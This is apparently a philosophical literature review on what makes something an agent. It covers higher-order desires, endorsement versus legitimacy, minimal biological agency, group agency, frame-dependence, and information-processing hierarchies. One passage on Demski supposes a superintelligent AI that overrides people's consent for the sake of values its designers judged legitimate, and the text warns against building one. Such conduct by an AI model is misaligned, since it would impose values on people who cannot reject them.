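Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He imagines someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on their work. Part of making this decisive commitment is deciding that no further question about higher-order desires remains to be asked, so Frankfurt thinks the series doesn't end arbitrarily. Watson replies that it does, because the person has simply refused to go any higher. He adds that if the commitment is what matters, it might as well be a commitment to a course of action, since people usually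 ask what is worth doing rather than which of their desires should move them.

Watson's own account replaces the levels with two systems, one containing what a person values and the other what moves them to act. A kleptomaniac's desire to steal moves him regardless of what he judges worthwhile. The account avoids the regress because nobody can step back from all their values at once, since rejecting one value means relying on others.

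Peeters argues in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt's later revisions to his answer stop the regress but don't provide sufficient grounds for personhood. Rostbøll similarly objects to Frankfurt's later idea that a free person is satisfied with the harmony of all their desires. That description very nearly fits a wanton, and it might also fit a contented dog.

A formal criterion can't pick out persons just by counting levels of control. A thermostat may have a timer that lowers its setting at night and a holiday switch that overrides the timer. That gives it three levels of control, but nobody would call it a person.

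### Endorsement and legitimacy

Demski uses two concepts, endorsement and legitimacy, to handle the difference between humans and other agents. He compares endorsement to utility and legitimacy to goodness. An agent's utility function can represent any preferences, whereas goodness is what we care about. Similarly, endorsement can hold between any observer and any candidate, while legitimacy concerns the ways of changing beliefs and values that humans have reason to accept.

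Correct proofs and well-conducted science are legitimate because they reliably tend towards the truth. Demski's examples of illegitimate changes include taking a pill that makes you want to murder people, and wireheading, which means stimulating your own reward system directly instead of getting what it is supposed to reward. Only some drugs affect reasoning in legitimate ways.

Legitimacy isn't simply a matter of what people endorse at the time. A child may feel that adults are forcing maths homework on her, then be grateful years later because it led her to love the subject. But later gratitude doesn't establish legitimacy either. Someone who refuses an addictive drug today might become a willing addict after taking it, and we don't conclude that today's refusal was a mistake. Someone who took the murder pill would presumably be glad to have taken it, too.

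The homework and the pill can therefore both produce refusal followed by approval. To tell them apart, we have to look at how the change happened. Second-order volitions don't solve this, because a drug could change those too. Demski's remark about the truth helps with changes of belief, but he has no formula for legitimate changes of value.

Demski discusses legitimacy because it matters for AI. A system that follows human endorsement can, more or less, do only what people would consent to, so it could never insist that a child do homework. Demski suspects that in some sense we would prefer a system that follows legitimacy, but thinks we can only aim at particular forms of endorsement and hope that they come close enough. He warns against building a superintelligent system that overrides people's consent in selected cases for the sake of legitimacy. Its designers would be imposing their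 own guess about legitimate values on everyone else. Parents also impose a guess when they insist on homework, but the child can grow up and reject it, while people living under such a system might not be able to.

### Starting from a bacterium

Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, says that philosophers who take human intentional action as their model find it hard to give a positive account of simpler agency. In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, tried the opposite approach and started from very simple living systems. They propose three conditions:

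- *Individuality:* the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, as a cell does by producing its own membrane.
- *Interactional asymmetry:* the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
- *Normativity:* the system regulates this interaction according to norms of its own.

They apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
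|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell during passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits | no |
| Person having a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last column concerns a particular interaction, since the person with the tremor is plainly an agent when she reaches for a glass.

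The asymmetry condition is the hardest to make precise. We might say that an agent supplies the energy for its actions, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. We might look for statistical signs that changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings. But someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, except for a split second. Barandiaran and colleagues instead say that an agent changes the *conditions* of its interaction. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of its surroundings and Q the conditions under which they affect each other:

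dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

The first two lines are symmetrical because the system and its surroundings affect each other. In the last line, the system's state changes some of the conditions over a period T. For example, the diver uses her muscles to leave the ground, and gravity then pulls her down. Taken literally, the equation also fits a ball that rolls off a table, since the ball's position ends its contact with the surface, so the other two conditions have to exclude the ball.

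Normativity distinguishes a bacterium from a planet, which can't fail to obey the law of gravity. A bacterium has to keep repairing itself to exist, and it will fall apart if it fails to find food, so some outcomes are bad for it whether or not anybody is watching. *Defining Agency* concludes that an agent is an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its relation to its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so.

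The ant and the child meet this definition, and the rock doesn't. The thermostat fails because the temperature setting matters only to the people in the room. The chess program fails for a similar reason, although it pursues checkmate effectively. The definition doesn't limit agency to living things, since a machine that maintained itself could qualify.

Humans are a harder case than bacteria because they can act against their own survival, as a hunger striker does. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms that sustain a psychological or cultural form of life instead of a body, so they could say that the hunger striker is sustaining her political identity. This is plausible, but that norm is harder to identify than a bacterium's need for food. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, argues that agency extends continuously from protocells to human autonomy, with goals taking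 the place of physical equilibria.

### Companies and a tidying robot

In their book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit require only that an agent have representations of how things are, motivations about how things should be, and the capacity to act on both. Their example is a small robot that moves around a table and stands up any cylinder it detects lying on its side. The robot is an agent by their definition but not by that of Barandiaran and colleagues, because a fallen cylinder does the robot no harm.

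List and Pettit think that groups can be agents too, as long as they form consistent attitudes. Majority voting doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that a company's three directors agree to launch a product if and only if it is both safe and profitable:

| | Safe? | Profitable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | yes | no | no |
| Director C | no | yes | no |
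| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. The company could avoid this by voting only on safety and profitability and using those results to decide on the launch. It would then launch the product against the wishes of two of its three directors. An observer who knew only what most directors thought about the launch would predict the wrong decision, which is a good reason to attribute the decision to the company as a whole.

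A company also does some of what Barandiaran and colleagues require, since it replaces staff who leave and has to earn enough to keep going. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk argues that only an approach like theirs can establish autonomous agency for groups and for combinations of humans and machines. In her view, the traditional account based on intentions can't do so for systems that contain humans but aren't human themselves.

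### A thermostat in two frames

Barandiaran and colleagues insist that an agent must draw its own boundary. If an observer has to draw it, they argue, we need another observer to draw the first one's boundary, and so on forever. Abel and colleagues, whose four-part definition builds on the same conditions, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that each of the four parts requires an arbitrary choice of its own. To set up a reference frame for a thermostat, an observer has to choose:

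- **a boundary**, such as the box on the wall or the box together with the boiler
- **a set of causal variables** for deciding where its actions originate, which may or may not include its designer
- **a principle for recognising meaningful goals**, since even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20°C could have the goal of doing so
- **a class of changes that count as adapting**

The last choice alone can change whether a system counts as an agent. The thermostat adapts every time it switches the boiler on or off if any change in output counts as adapting, but never adapts if only a change in its rule counts. Where we draw the agent's boundary also matters for more complicated systems. Abel and colleagues cite work by Nan Jiang on a learning program that contains a neural network. We can include the whole network in the agent or only its last few layers, and the best policy may depend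 on which we choose.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a mathematical definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof of their claim. They make a good case that we need to choose a frame, but a weaker one that the choice is arbitrary. Sensible observers can disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent, but it doesn't follow that they could also disagree about a child. Speed depends on a reference frame too, but physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and they know which quantities are the same in every frame. Nobody has yet provided such rules for agency. Abel and colleagues also suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, which would give us a reason to prefer some frames to others.

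The regress of observers is a weaker objection than it appears, because we can write a frame down and let a computer apply it without first proving that whoever chose it is an agent. Still, a cell's membrane gives us a better reason to draw a boundary around the cell than we have to draw one around a desk and its lamp.

### Looking for agency in the mechanism

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. This is an objection to the conclusion, and it doesn't identify a mistake in the argument. Their alternative is to examine how a system processes information, because behaviour alone can mislead. The best poker player at the table may lose through bad luck, for example. They distinguish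 three classes:

- Class I systems react without memory. Their output is the input multiplied by some factor, plus noise, so we could work backwards from the output to the input.
- Class II systems can have a memory and transform the input in ways that we can't reverse, but the rule for doing so is fixed.
- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own activity.

One proposal is that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't enough. Its examples of Class II systems include people with a form of blindsight, who respond to things they aren't conscious of seeing and report no sense of agency over those responses.

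Thermostats are a problem here too. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers generally use both terms for a controller that is fully on or fully off. Even the simplest such thermostat seems to belong in Class II by their own formulas, because knowing only that the heating is on doesn't tell us whether the room is at 12°C or 15°C.

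The line between Class II and Class III is more important, and it also depends on how we describe the system. Suppose a heating controller multiplies the gap between the actual and desired temperatures by a number *g*, and increases *g* whenever the room warms up too slowly. If we count *g* as part of the rule, the controller is in Class III because its rule changes. If we count *g* as part of the controller's memory, it is in Class II because a single fixed rule specifies how to use and update *g*. Abel and colleagues have this kind of choice in mind, so we still need a frame even when we look inside the system.

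In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) argue that predicting behaviour by attributing goals doesn't explain what starts an action. They count the work of Kenton and colleagues among the approaches that describe agents only from outside. They divide agency into four levels: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and *agent determinism*, in which the agent itself determines what it does. They say that most approaches based on the intentional stance start at the lowest level, while philosophers who write about free will and moral responsibility usually assume the highest. This would put humans and simpler systems on one scale, but Ohmura and colleagues accept that researchers may disagree about where on it agency begins.

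Ohmura and colleagues' own model is meant to explain the highest level. A feature of a system *supervenes* on its parts if it can't change unless something about the parts changes. Brain waves in an EEG recording, for example, supervene on the activity of neurons. It is hard to see how such a feature could cause anything in its own right, since nobody can change it without changing the parts. Ohmura and colleagues propose that a system can have several of these higher-level features and a sequence that determines how they combine into a target. They argue that this sequence doesn't supervene on the parts, so it can follow laws of its own. Feedback then adjusts the parts until they match the target, without violating any physical law.

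As a rough example, the position of a mouse's body determines how far it is from the cheese and from its hole, but not which distance the mouse is trying to reduce. If the mouse switches from the cheese to the hole, its target changes before its body moves. But something in the mouse's brain must record which target it is pursuing. If we count that record among the parts, the target can't change unless the parts do, so it no longer seems independent of them.
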